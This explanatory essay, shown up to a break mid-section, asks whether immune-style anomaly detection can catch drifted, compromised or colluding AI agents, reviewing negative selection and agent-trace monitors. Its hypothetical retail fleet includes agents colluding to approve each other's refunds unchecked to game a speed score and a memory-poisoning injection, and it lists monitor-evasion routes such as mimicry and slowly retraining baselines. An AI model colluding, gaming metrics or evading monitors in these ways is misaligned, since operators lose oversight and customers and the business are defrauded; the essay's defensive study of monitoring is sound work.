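# Can self–nonself anomaly detection catch drifted or compromised AI agents?

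## The immune analogy and the case for applying it to AI agents

Self–nonself detection is a way of monitoring computer systems that takes its main idea from immunology. A program observes a system during normal operation and builds a picture of *self*, the set of data or behaviour that it will treat as normal. It then raises an alarm at anything outside self, which is called *nonself* whether or not it is harmful. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, the immunologist Alan Perelson and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994) and tried it on computer viruses. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, counts their paper as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

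The idea has since returned in work on AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or e-mail. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-layer defence for these agents, with counterparts to skin, white blood cells and immune memory, because agents now keep memories, call tools and work with one another. Any of these can cause an agent whose training went well to go wrong later.

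### How the body spares its own tissue

T cells are white blood cells that recognise infection. Each carries receptors of a particular shape, which bind to some protein fragments and not others. The body makes these receptors by combining genes at random, which could in theory yield more than 10<sup>15</sup> different ones, according to the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025). With so many shapes, some T cell will probably fit a microbe that the body has never encountered. The same randomness produces T cells that bind to the body's own tissue and could attack it.

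T cells mature in the thymus, where proteins from the rest of the body circulate. A young T cell that binds to one of these proteins dies, while those that bind to none survive and enter the bloodstream. Immunologists call this negative selection, or clonal deletion. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) reports that only 2% of immature T cells leave the thymus as working cells, though nobody knew how much of the loss was due to negative selection. Because of this selection, a mature T cell that binds to something has probably found something foreign, so the body can detect microbes without a catalogue of them.

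The filter misses more self-reactive T cells than this account suggests. *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* (Sodi, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that deletion is "at best not complete". By one theoretical estimate, each T cell meets only 1% to 5% of the body's own protein fragments while it matures. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* cites a proposal that up to 4% of one major class of circulating T cells are specific to self. Healthy people mostly stay healthy because other mechanisms restrain these cells, including regulatory T cells, which suppress other T cells.

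So Forrest's group borrowed a simpler biology than the one immunologists now describe. The computer method has to be judged by its own results, but these showed much the same problem. Forrest and Hofmeyr (2001), in *Engineering an Immune System*, report that censoring alone left their network monitor with too many false alarms, and that they had to add a second check on detectors that had already matured.

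### What Forrest's group took from immunology

Computer security in the 1990s relied heavily on getting things right in advance. In *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) write that this approach assumes people can specify a security policy correctly, write programs that implement it correctly, and configure the machines correctly. They considered all three assumptions false in practice because vendors, administrators and users constantly change their systems. The immune system appealed to them because it keeps most people alive for seventy years even though it makes mistakes and its parts are short-lived and unreliable.

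One feature they wanted to copy was distribution. No central organ directs the search for infection, and a single white blood cell can respond to what it encounters. A network could spread its detectors over many machines, each covering a part of nonself, so that an intruder could not stop all detection by disabling one machine.

In 1994, Forrest and colleagues also wanted every copy of the protection to be different. If a thousand machines run the same defence, an intruder who learns to get past it on one can get past it on all of them. If each machine has its own set of detectors, another set will probably catch an intrusion that one misses. Each set can then be small, use few resources and miss a fair amount. They openly acknowledged and accepted that this made intrusion at any one site somewhat more likely.

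They also wanted to detect attacks without a list of known ones. Most virus scanners of the time searched for patterns their makers had already seen, so a new virus could spread undetected until somebody analysed it.

Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy has limits. Confidentiality is a large part of computer security, but bodies have no secrets to protect. Designers must also choose what a detector monitors. The immune system inspects protein fragments, so it cannot protect the body against radiation, which leaves no foreign protein behind. In a computer, Forrest and colleagues could have defined self through network traffic, memory access or even typing patterns. They chose short sequences of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.

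With AI agents, that choice is open again. A monitor could look at an agent's words, its tool calls, its messages to other agents or the notes it keeps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) instead defines self by origin, labelling every message in an agent's context with its source, which may be the user, a tool, a retrieved document or the agent itself. These labels help an agent decide what to trust, but they require no record of past behaviour, unlike self in the older sense, which a detector learns from such a record.

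### Anomalies, signatures and the four outcomes

Security engineers distinguish two ways of detecting threats, one of which is to match signatures. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by the US standards agency NIST, describes a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. One of its examples is an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe". A scanner with that signature will catch every identical copy, but the signature no longer matches if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe".

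Anomaly detection instead compares current behaviour with a record of past behaviour, the *baseline*, and raises an alarm when the two differ. It needs no description of any particular attack, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. In NIST's example, web traffic normally takes up 13% of a network's capacity during working hours, and the detector alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. A fixed baseline stays the same, while an adaptive one changes as new events come in. Anomaly alarms leave analysts more work because they indicate only that something is different, and analysts often struggle to find the cause.

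Any detector, of either sort, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The detector raises an alarm | The detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The behaviour is harmful** | Hit | Miss (false negative) |
| **The behaviour is harmless** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence |

An operator who makes the detector more sensitive will usually get fewer misses but more false alarms, and vice versa. According to NIST, many organisations prefer the extra false alarms. In 1997, Forrest and colleagues leaned towards accepting more misses, because they wanted several layers of defence and one layer may catch what another misses. A false alarm resembles an autoimmune reaction, so Shen and colleagues propose an "Autoimmunity Rate" to measure how often a defence intervenes against an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

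Two more quantities describe how useful the alarms are. The *base rate* is the share of all monitored events that are harmful. *Precision* is the share of alarms that point to harmful events, so if a detector raises 40 alarms in a week and 10 of them point to harmful events, its precision is 25%.

### Drift, compromise and collusion in a fleet of 500

An agent repeatedly takes an action, such as a tool call, observes the result, and chooses its next action based on everything so far. *TraceAegis* (2025) defines an agent's behaviour as a rule that maps a history of actions and observations to the next action. The ordered record of that history is a *trace*, which is the data a monitor uses.

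Suppose a retailer runs 500 customer-service agents, all copies of one language model. Each agent reads a customer's messages, looks up the order, and can pay a refund of up to £50. Larger refunds need a second agent's approval. All 500 write short notes, such as which courier is late this week or which kettle has a faulty lid, in a shared store that they consult before each conversation. The store is a *persistent memory* because the agents keep it between tasks and read it later. The 500 agents are a *fleet*, meaning many agents that one operator runs or that share one environment.

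In March the agents ask for a photograph before they refund a broken item. Some customers complain, and one agent writes a note that conversations go more smoothly without the request. Other agents read the note, act on it and add similar ones. By June hardly any agent asks for a photograph. This is *drift*, a gradual change in behaviour that no outsider intended. Drift may be a fault or useful learning. For example, the retailer might find that requiring photographs had cost more in lost customers than it saved in fraud.

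Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses "drift" more narrowly, for a progressive decline in how well agents behave, decide and work together. The paper describes an agent that assigns work to three specialists and, over hundreds of interactions, comes to favour some of them over others. Each step is too small to show up in an isolated test. Rath's figures for how often such drift happens come from simulations, so the example illustrates the idea but provides little evidence about real fleets of agents.

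*Compromise* is a change in an agent's behaviour that an attacker causes. For example, a fraudster opens a chat about a late parcel and inserts a line that looks like a notice from head office, saying that customers who quote a certain code have already sent their photograph. An agent copies the line into the shared notes. *TraceAegis* identifies user input and tool responses as the two main routes for such attacks. Shared notes can also delay the effect, since another agent may act on the line weeks after the fraudster has left.

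*Collusion* means agents act together towards an end their operators did not authorise. Suppose the retailer scores its agents by how quickly they close cases. Refunds above £50 are slow because a second agent has to check them. Two dozen agents begin to approve one another's requests without checking them, and they leave notes about which colleagues approve quickly. Any single approval looks ordinary, so the collusion is visible only in the pattern of who approves whom.

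The boundary between drift and compromise is not always clear. The habit of skipping photographs might arise by itself, as above, and members of a bargain-hunters' forum might then hear of it in July. Hundreds of people claim for kettles that never broke, and many add that nobody asked for a photograph last time. The agents write this down too, which strengthens the habit. The change began as drift and became compromise at about the point where messages from people who wanted free goods started to shape the notes, although few of those people would call themselves attackers and some of them were telling the truth. A trace doesn't record anyone's intentions, so the same entries would fit either label. The distinction still matters to the retailer because correcting the notes is enough to undo drift, but after a compromise it must also keep the outsiders' text from getting back in.

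Shen and colleagues treat compromise and drift as ends of one continuum. They describe security as defence against nonself and health as the preservation of self, including an agent's original goals. Much of the immune analogy's appeal here is that one detector, trained on normal behaviour, might catch both.

### Seven premises

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a monitor tracking the distribution of an agent's decisions over time could detect sudden shifts within a session and slow drift across sessions. The monitor would need baselines that persist between sessions, which the survey finds current agent frameworks do not keep. Building them would be worthwhile if an operator could learn a fleet's normal behaviour, investigate departures from it, and find most drift, compromise and collusion before they do serious damage. The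 conclusion that an operator could do this rests on seven premises, several of which Forrest's group stated explicitly for older systems.

1. *Normal behaviour is regular enough to learn.* There has to be some feature of behaviour that recurs in ordinary work and changes when something goes wrong. Forrest and colleagues asked for one that is compact and present throughout the protected system. For the retailer it might be the order in which an agent looks up a purchase, asks for proof and pays.

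2. *False alarms are few enough to investigate.* Somebody has to look into each alarm. What counts is the number of alarms in a day against the number of people available, and a low error rate per conversation does not settle that for a fleet that holds thousands of conversations.

3. *What is unusual is usually what is harmful.* A detector measures distance from the baseline, while the operator cares about harm. Even for the body the link is in dispute, and Forrest and Hofmeyr mention the rival view of the immune system as a detector of danger.

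4. *A harmful agent cannot stay inside normal.* Some microbes have come to resemble human cells, which serves them as camouflage. The equivalent in computing is *mimicry*, harmful behaviour in a form that the detector accepts as self. The premise holds that doing real damage forces an agent, sooner or later, to do something that its baseline does not contain.

5. *Normal holds still, or operators can relearn it safely.* In 1994 Forrest and colleagues thought their method best for data that stay fairly stable. A fixed baseline goes out of date as the work changes. An adaptive one keeps up, but Somayaji and colleagues saw that malicious users could then "train" it, for instance by raising their activity so slowly that each step passes for normal.

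6. *The record behind the baseline is clean.* The 1994 method depends on a guarantee that the protected data are uncorrupted when the program generates its detectors. If the retailer's monitor had learned from the conversations of June, it would have taken the missing photographs for part of self.

7. *Agents do not go wrong together unseen.* One way to judge an agent is to compare it with its neighbours, and this works only while most of the neighbours are sound. Forrest's group wanted every copy of the protection to differ from the next. The retailer's agents share a model and a notebook, so a single bad note can shift all 500 at once without any collusion among them, and colluding agents can each keep to their usual routine. The premise holds that in both cases some sign would still reach the operator.

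## Detectors for everything that is not self

Researchers now call the 1994 method of Forrest and colleagues negative selection, after the process in the thymus. It produces a set of patterns that normal data lack and raises an alarm when one of them appears, whereas most methods of learning what is normal produce a description of normal data.

Forrest and colleagues argued that a few dozen detectors could catch most random changes to a small program, though they conceded that the approach looks unpromising. There are about 4.3 billion different 32-bit strings, and a small program contains a few hundred of them, so nearly all possible strings are nonself.

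### From random strings to detectors

The program first cuts the data that it has to protect into strings of equal length. In the paper's example, 32 bits of data become eight strings of four bits:

0010 1000 1001 0000 0100 0010 1001 0011

These strings are self. The program then generates random four-bit strings as candidates, in this case 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001, and compares each one with every string in self. It discards 1000 and 1001 because both occur in self. The other two, 0111 and 0101, become detectors. Forrest and colleagues called this step censoring.

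The program then keeps comparing the protected data with the detectors. Suppose a virus flips one bit of the last string, changing 0011 to 0111. The altered string is now the same as a detector, so the program reports a change.

This small example requires the two strings to be identical. With 32-bit strings, a detector would match only one string in 4.3 billion. Forrest and colleagues therefore used a looser rule, under which two strings match if they have the same symbols in at least *r* contiguous positions. They illustrated it with *r* = 2 and a self of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The program discards the candidate 1000 because it has the same last three bits as 0000, and 1100 because it has the same last two. The candidate 1101 becomes a detector because it doesn't agree with any of the four strings in two neighbouring positions.

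A small *r* makes each detector cover more of nonself. It also makes candidates more likely to match something in self, so fewer of them survive censoring.

### The price of a larger self

How many candidates does the program have to try? The answer depends on P<sub>M</sub>, the probability that two random strings match. For strings of length *l* over an alphabet of *m* symbols, it is roughly

P<sub>M</sub> ≈ m<sup>−r</sup> [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1].

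With 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, P<sub>M</sub> is about 0.05.

Let N<sub>S</sub> be the number of strings in self. A candidate survives only if it matches none of them, which happens with probability (1 − P<sub>M</sub>)<sup>N<sub>S</sub></sup>. Let P<sub>f</sub> be the probability that the finished detectors all miss a random change. To achieve a given P<sub>f</sub>, the program needs about −ln(P<sub>f</sub>)/P<sub>M</sub> detectors, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a miss rate of 10%, that is 46 detectors.

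The size of self does not appear in this calculation. In theory, 46 detectors are enough whether self has a hundred strings or a million, and Forrest and colleagues took this to mean that the method could protect very large data sets efficiently. The cost comes in at the censoring stage. Dividing the number of detectors by the share of candidates that survive gives the number of candidates, N<sub>R0</sub>:

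N<sub>R0</sub> = −ln(P<sub>f</sub>) / (P<sub>M</sub> (1 − P<sub>M</sub>)<sup>N<sub>S</sub></sup>)

Here N<sub>S</sub> is an exponent, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with self.

Forrest and colleagues tested the formula experimentally. In each trial they generated a random self, made 46 detectors, replaced one string in self with a random one and checked whether any detector matched the new string. They ran 1,000 trials for each size of self. With 128 strings in self, the detectors caught 84.3% of the changes, and the researchers had to try about 35,000 candidates to find those detectors. The last row below applies the formula to a self of 256 strings.

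| Strings in self | Candidates, by the formula | Candidates, in the trials | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 239 | 240 | 9.9% |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 | 12.4% |
| 96 | 6,458 | 6,618 | 13.0% |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 15.7% |
| 256 | about 24 million | – | – |

About one candidate in 730 survives with 128 strings in self, and about one in 530,000 with 256, even though 256 strings of 32 bits are only one kilobyte of data. The miss rate also rose gradually, although the formula predicts 9.4% for every row. The surviving detectors probably overlap more as self leaves less space for them, which the formula does not account for.

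Making the matching rule stricter as self gets larger slows the growth in the number of candidates, which is lowest when P<sub>M</sub> is about 1/N<sub>S</sub>. For 256 strings, the program would then need only about 1,600 candidates, but it would have to keep about 590 of them as detectors instead of 46. The operator would also have to change the rule whenever self grew much, and Forrest and colleagues wanted a remedy that didn't require this.

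Real programs were easier to protect than random strings. Forrest and colleagues infected a small DOS program, represented as 655 strings, with a virus called Timid. Ten detectors caught essentially every infection, and finding them took about 7,300 candidates, compared with roughly 100 million predicted by the formula. Real code is repetitive, so its strings occupy a small part of the available space and leave more room for detectors. Timid was also easy to detect because it adds 300 bytes to the file, which introduces many new strings at once. When the researchers changed a single character in another program, 50 detectors caught the change 38% of the time and 100 detectors caught it 76%.

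The method needs a stable, uncorrupted self. It also cannot detect deletions, because a detector can match only a string that is present.

The retailer's customer-service agents drifted by leaving something out, and whether the method could catch this depends on how the operator turns behaviour into strings. If self is a list of single actions (look up the order, ask for a photograph, pay the refund), an agent that skips the photograph still performs only listed actions, so no detector responds. If each string instead records two actions in a row, "look up, pay" is new and a detector can match it.

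### Tests on network traffic and images

Watching a network is a much bigger job than protecting a file. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, tried the method on public records of real network traffic. The records covered 15 to 20 minutes, with one set free of intrusions and four sets collected during simulated attacks, such as password guessing. LISYS, an earlier network monitor from Forrest's group, described each connection only by the two computers and the service between them. Kim and Bentley thought this was too little information to reveal many kinds of intrusion, so they used 33 fields, including the connection's duration and number of packets. They sorted each field's values into up to ten bands, so that each connection became a string of 33 digits.

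They defined self as one of their smaller classes of traffic, 192 connections to outside computers on the e-mail port. They made detectors from 154 of these and kept the other 38 for testing.

According to the formula, with *r* = 4, only 955 candidates should have been needed to produce the 535 detectors required for a detection rate of 80%. The program ran for a day and found none. The formula assumes random strings, and records of network connections are far from random.

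Kim and Bentley then raised *r* to 9, and more than a third of the candidates survived. Each detector still took over a minute to make on their 400 MHz computer, so they stopped at 1,000, after about 20 hours. These detectors flagged less than 16% of the connections in each of the four attack sets. They also flagged 12.6% of the normal connections held back for testing, so an alarm did little to distinguish attacks from normal connections.

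Thirty-eight connections are too few for a reliable false-alarm rate, and Kim and Bentley suspected that the normal and attack sets overlapped, which is likely when ordinary users are on the network during an attack. But a thousand detectors also caught only 2.3% of 500 random strings. Overlap can hardly explain that result, so the detectors covered almost none of nonself.

They calculated that a detection rate of 80% would take 643,775,165 detectors and 1,429 years on the same computer. The estimate is rough at best, because it comes from the theory that had just failed so badly. Even so, a computer a thousand times faster would need more than a year to learn one class of e-mail traffic from a 20-minute recording.

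Besides speed, the rule of contiguous positions was a problem. It compares neighbouring fields, so it is poor at catching an attack that appears as an odd combination of distant fields, such as the second and the thirtieth. Kim and Bentley concluded that some other process should create the detectors and that negative selection should only remove the bad ones.

Other researchers replaced strings with points and spheres. Each connection is a point whose coordinates are its measurements, and each detector is a sphere that contains no normal point. In *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, Stibor (2006) compared this version with the one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that maps normal examples into a space of many dimensions and finds a boundary with nearly all of them on one side. He tested both on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a large collection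 of network connections with 41 fields each. The spheres caught at most 2.7% of the attacks, while the support vector machine caught 99.8% and raised false alarms on about 1% of normal connections.

Stibor's test makes the support vector machine's false-alarm rate and detection rate both look better than they should. He tested each method on the same normal connections that he had trained it on, which keeps false alarms low. Nearly 99% of the attacks were attempts to put a computer out of service, for example by flooding it with traffic, so the result is weak evidence about subtler break-ins. But both methods had the same data, and the gap between 2.7% and 99.8% is too wide for these flaws to explain.

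The spheres failed because one or two huge ones can contain nearly every random point and still miss the attacks, which are not scattered at random. A sphere of radius 3 in 41 dimensions has a volume of about 50 billion, while the cube that holds all the data has a volume of 1. The program draws random points and stops making detectors once a long enough run of points has landed inside existing ones. In Stibor's tests it stopped after 1.4 detectors on average.

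The spheres work well in few dimensions. Stibor also tested them on the classic iris dataset, which has four measurements per flower. After training on half the examples of one species, the spheres detected 99.97% of flowers from the other species and raised false alarms on 1.3% of flowers from the training species. The support vector machine raised false alarms on at least 5%. Negative selection might therefore suit an operator who could summarise an agent's behaviour in four numbers, but a monitor that represented each message by hundreds of numbers would run into the volume problem.

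In *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection*, Stibor and Timmis (2007) went up to 784 dimensions, using images of handwritten digits. They treated one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The program that generates the spheres never finished, even when they cut its training set to 60 images.

They also tried the reverse, putting a sphere around each normal image and raising an alarm at anything outside all the spheres. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, this caught 83% of the other digits, while the support vector machine caught 76% at 11%. The method was slow, though, because it may have to compare a new image with every stored one. One digit at one setting took about two hours, while the support vector machine's entire run took less than five minutes.

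Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) found in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* that both kinds of sphere needed examples of anomalies as well as normal data to become accurate, largely because somebody has to choose a radius. The support vector machine needed only normal examples. This counts against negative selection, because the attraction of the immune analogy was that a detector could do without examples of attacks.

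### Algorithms that skip the detectors

Kim and Bentley tested a crude way of making detectors, and better ones already existed. By 1996, D'haeseleer and colleagues had a method whose running time grew only in proportion to the size of self. But its time and memory still roughly doubled each time *r* increased by one, and Stibor found the same kind of growth in every generator he reviewed. He suspected that no method of listing all the detectors could avoid it, though he had no proof.

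The algorithms in Liśkiewicz and Textor's *Negative Selection Algorithms Without Generating Detectors* (2010) build one compressed structure that represents every possible detector that matches nothing in self, which avoids listing the detectors individually. Textor, in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, explains that for some types of detector a computer can build this structure in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the input size and not exponentially. The program then uses the structure to count how many detectors match a new string. This count is the string's anomaly score, and the operator decides how high it must be to raise an alarm.

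So the exponential running time of random search is no longer a decisive objection, at least for strings, though Textor warns that one version is still quite slow and may be too slow for big files with large alphabets. The structure also covers the parts of nonself that a random sample of detectors misses.

Other gaps remain because they come from the matching rule itself. If self consists of 0001 and 1000, and *r* = 3, no detector for the string 0000 can exist. Any detector that matches 0000 must begin or end with 000. One that begins with 000 also matches 0001, and one that ends with 000 also matches 1000, so censoring removes both. Researchers call such undetectable strings holes.

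Eliminating every hole would be a mistake. Training data never include all normal behaviour, and Stibor points out that without holes a detector would raise an alarm at every normal string it had not seen before. Ideally the holes contain the normal behaviour missing from the training data, and no attacks. Where they fall depends on *r* and on how the operator encodes the data, and a faster algorithm doesn't help with either choice. In one of Stibor's experiments, each string held two coordinates of eight bits. With *r* below 8 the holes were in the wrong places, and with *r* = 10 they were mostly where they should be. With *r* above 11, detectors began to cover normal points as well.

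An attacker might also exploit the holes. Forrest and colleagues noted in 1994 that their method would miss a virus made entirely of strings that already occur in self. They thought such a virus would be very hard to write, and proposed splitting the data into strings of a different length at each site to make it even harder.

### Whether nonself is worth describing

Ebner and colleagues objected in 2002 that self is usually much smaller than nonself, so it would make more sense to describe self. Garrett discusses this objection and the replies to it in *How Do We Evaluate Artificial Immune Systems?* One reply is that separate detectors show roughly where an anomaly lies. Another is that a program can make detectors without knowing anything about the space of possible data. Neither reply is strong, because a program that stores normal strings can also report which part of a new string is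 unfamiliar, and it needs no more prior knowledge.

A full set of Textor's simplest detectors, called *r*-chunks, produces exactly the same alarms as a description of self. Each *r*-chunk is a run of *r* symbols at a fixed position, and the full set contains every run that self never has at that position. The number of detectors that match a new string is therefore the number of its runs that self lacks. A program can get the same number by storing the runs that self does have and looking up each run in the new string.

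Detectors for nonself and a description of self differ when each machine holds only a part. A machine with a tenth of the detectors misses more intrusions but raises no extra false alarms. If it instead held a tenth of the description of self, it would raise an alarm at most of the normal behaviour in the other nine tenths. Detectors therefore had an advantage for Forrest's group, which in the 1990s wanted many small, different monitors with no centre. The retailer has little use for this advantage because it runs all 500 agents itself and can keep their traces in one place.

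Secrecy may be another advantage. Garrett describes a prototype "negative database" by Esponda and Forrest, which stores only what the real data do not contain. Recovering the real data from it is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. A similar approach might let an outside firm monitor the retailer's agents without holding customers' records, although recovering the records could still be easy in typical cases.

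In 2005, Garrett judged negative selection distinct from other methods and able to do some things they could not. He was unsure whether it gave better results and found no evidence that it was faster. The comparisons by Stibor and his colleagues have since weakened the case that it gives better results, at least on data with many dimensions.

An operator of AI agents would therefore do better to start from a description of self, unless the monitoring has to be spread over machines that cannot share that description. The poor results of negative selection do not count against anomaly detection in general, since the support vector machine learned from the same normal connections on which the spherical detectors failed. Forrest's group also described self directly when it turned to running programs, storing the short sequences of system calls that each program normally makes.

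## Whether normal behaviour can be learned

Premise 1 is that some feature of behaviour recurs in ordinary work and changes when something goes wrong. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) found such a feature for Unix programs in the order of their system calls. The study monitored only programs that run with an administrator's powers, because these can do the most damage and have a limited range of behaviour. It ignored the details of each call, such as which file a program opened, to test how well a simple description would work.

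### Self as short runs of system calls

A program can make its calls in so many different orders that a complete run will often be new. Over a few calls, though, the order is very consistent. The method therefore slides a short window along a trace and records which calls follow each call, and at what distance. Forrest and colleagues illustrated this with a window of four calls and the following normal trace, in which "mmap" maps a file into memory and "getrlimit" asks how much of a resource the program may use:

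open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |

This table is self. Now suppose that a new trace has "open" instead of "mmap" as its fourth call:

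open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four pairs in the new trace are missing from the table: "open" followed by "open" three places later, "read" followed by "open" two places later, "open" followed directly by "open", and "open" followed by "getrlimit" two places later.

The trace contains 18 pairs, because each of the first five calls has three followers inside the window, the sixth has two and the seventh has one. For a trace of *L* calls and a window that extends *k* places ahead, the total is *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2). One changed call therefore produced 4 of 18 possible mismatches, or 22%.

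### From test messages to live printing

The main test was on sendmail, a complex program that sends and receives e-mail. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could. The messages ranged from one line to 300,000 bytes, and some bounced or needed forwarding. They produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database held only about 1,500 entries, each a pair of calls at a given distance, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

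The database of normal sendmail behaviour covered an estimated 0.00005% of all possible patterns. Sendmail could probably never produce most of the others, so the figure makes the method look more selective than it is. Still, the method needed the set of normal patterns, or "self", to be small, because if ordinary mail had produced every possible pattern, no attack could have produced a new one.

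They then compared other traces with the database:

| What ran | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Other programs, from a web server to a detailed file listing | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Attack that makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack that replaces part of the running program, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Two break-in attempts that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two addresses that forward mail to each other endlessly | 1.8% |
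| "Decode" attack, which uses an old mail alias to overwrite a file | 0.3% |

An attack on the printing program lpr had a mismatch rate of 1.4% against lpr's database. The decode attack was the hardest to detect, with only 24 mismatches, probably because it used a sendmail feature much as intended.

These percentages are small, but the researchers were comparing them with zero, because they had added every mismatch from normal messages to the database until none remained. The experiment therefore could not show how often new, harmless mail would raise an alarm.

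Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, studied false alarms in live use. They recorded lpr running on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and on one at the University of New Mexico. They stored exact sequences of ten system calls, and the stored set for sendmail contained 1,318 of them. They scored each new sequence by how many positions differed from the most similar stored one, and raised an alarm when the score reached a threshold.

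After learning from 700 print jobs at MIT, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs. With 1,400 jobs, the rate fell by half. Hofmeyr and colleagues had only one attack on lpr to test and set the threshold to catch it, so the study provides little evidence about detection. Some of the false alarms were still useful, including one case where lpr had run out of disk space, which an administrator would want to know.

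MIT and New Mexico ran the same program, lpr, on the same operating system, but their databases differed greatly. In one comparison, only 40% of New Mexico's sequences also occurred at MIT. Both databases still gave almost identical results in detecting the attack. Normal behaviour for lpr could therefore be learned at each site, but one site could not simply have used the other's database.

Forrest and colleagues attributed the regularity to the programs' code, which rarely changes and has its system calls at fixed places. A program may take different branches between runs, but the calls within a branch keep their order. The programs also had narrow jobs, such as printing. Hofmeyr and colleagues contrasted these programs with human users, who do many different things and change their habits, and suspected that their simple method had worked because the data were so well structured.

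### What could serve as self for an agent

An AI agent is more like those users than like a mail program. A language model chooses each of its tool calls, so they are not fixed in code. The model usually picks its words by weighted random choice, called sampling, so the same request can lead to different actions.

An agent's operator could record the agent's tool calls, messages or answers to a fixed set of test questions. An operator with access to the model itself could also record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. All four vary for harmless reasons.

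| What the monitor records | New tasks | Random sampling | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call sequences | Bring new tools and new orders | Can change the route to the same result | Can change habits, such as how often the agent checks its work |
| Message content | Brings new subjects and vocabulary | Changes the wording, and sometimes the meaning | Can change style and length |
| Answers to fixed questions | Have no direct effect | Changes single answers, but less so the average of many | Can change many answers at once |
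| Activations | Change them along with the text | Affects them only through the text that the model writes | Usually make the old record useless |

### Tool-call sequences

An agent's tool calls are its closest equivalent to system calls. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, looked for patterns in 347 traces from one agent's eight days of real work, such as programming, web searches and writing documents. Deng labelled each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Some habits were strong; for example, after an executing step, the agent executed again 68% of the time and verified only 2.1% of the time. The model, instructions and tools stayed the same throughout, which made the behaviour easier to learn than it would be in most fleets.

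Deng leaves anomaly detection to future work, and it is unclear how well these labels would support it. Four labels allow only 64 three-step sequences, and varied work might well produce most of them, leaving few to count as nonself. Recording the actual tools would be more precise, but the agent had over 20, which allows more than 8,000 three-step sequences, and the traces contain only 3,015 steps. Sendmail also produced only a tiny fraction of its possible sequences, but it soon stopped producing new ones, whereas an agent might continue to.

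Deng also examined 2,000 public traces of a programming agent and found that larger models verified their work more often. So when an operator upgrades the model, the whole fleet's behaviour may change for a harmless reason.

An attack can also leave the order of tool calls unchanged. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studied sessions in which attackers altered what agents sent to their tools, what the tools returned, or both. The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, across 80 tasks such as managing files and searching databases. Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled sessions of both kinds and tested them on tasks left out of training.

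Zavrak measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A classifier given the names of the tools the agent called, the length of each response and a numerical code for the inputs reached only 0.64. The same type of classifier reached 0.92 when given the content of the calls and responses, and the best of the other methods reached 0.975.

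Unlike anomaly detectors, these classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so a detector that learned only from normal sessions would probably not do better than 0.64 with the same limited information. The high scores for content are less certain. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the classifiers may partly have recognised that model's style. Even with content, one classifier caught only 37% of the attacks that changed only the input to a tool.

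So the retailer's agent could look up the order, ask for a photograph and pay the refund in the usual sequence while sending the money to a fraudster's account. *TraceAegis* therefore checks both the sequence of calls and whether their content makes sense together. Zavrak reports that *TraceAegis* scored above 0.94 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision with the share of anomalies caught, but that it needs labelled templates for each scenario.

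*Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes an attempt to learn normal behaviour from the content of whole traces. The researchers converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaged the embeddings in each trace. Standard anomaly detectors, including the one-class support vector machine that had beaten negative selection on network data, scored an F1 below 0.70 because averaging hid the few steps that were wrong. A model that checked whether a trace fitted the task the user had set scored about 0.82.

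*TrajAD* (2026) moves further from the immune analogy by training on both normal traces and deliberately spoiled ones. In its experiments, general-purpose language models struggled to recognise the spoiled traces.

### LumiMAS and the content of messages

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that learns from the normal runs of a whole group of agents. It logs when the application and each agent start and finish, and every language model call, tool use and error. From these logs it computes 35 numbers for each agent's run, such as how long the run took, how much text the model read and wrote, how many tools failed and how often the agent repeated an action. It also converts everything the language model writes into embeddings.

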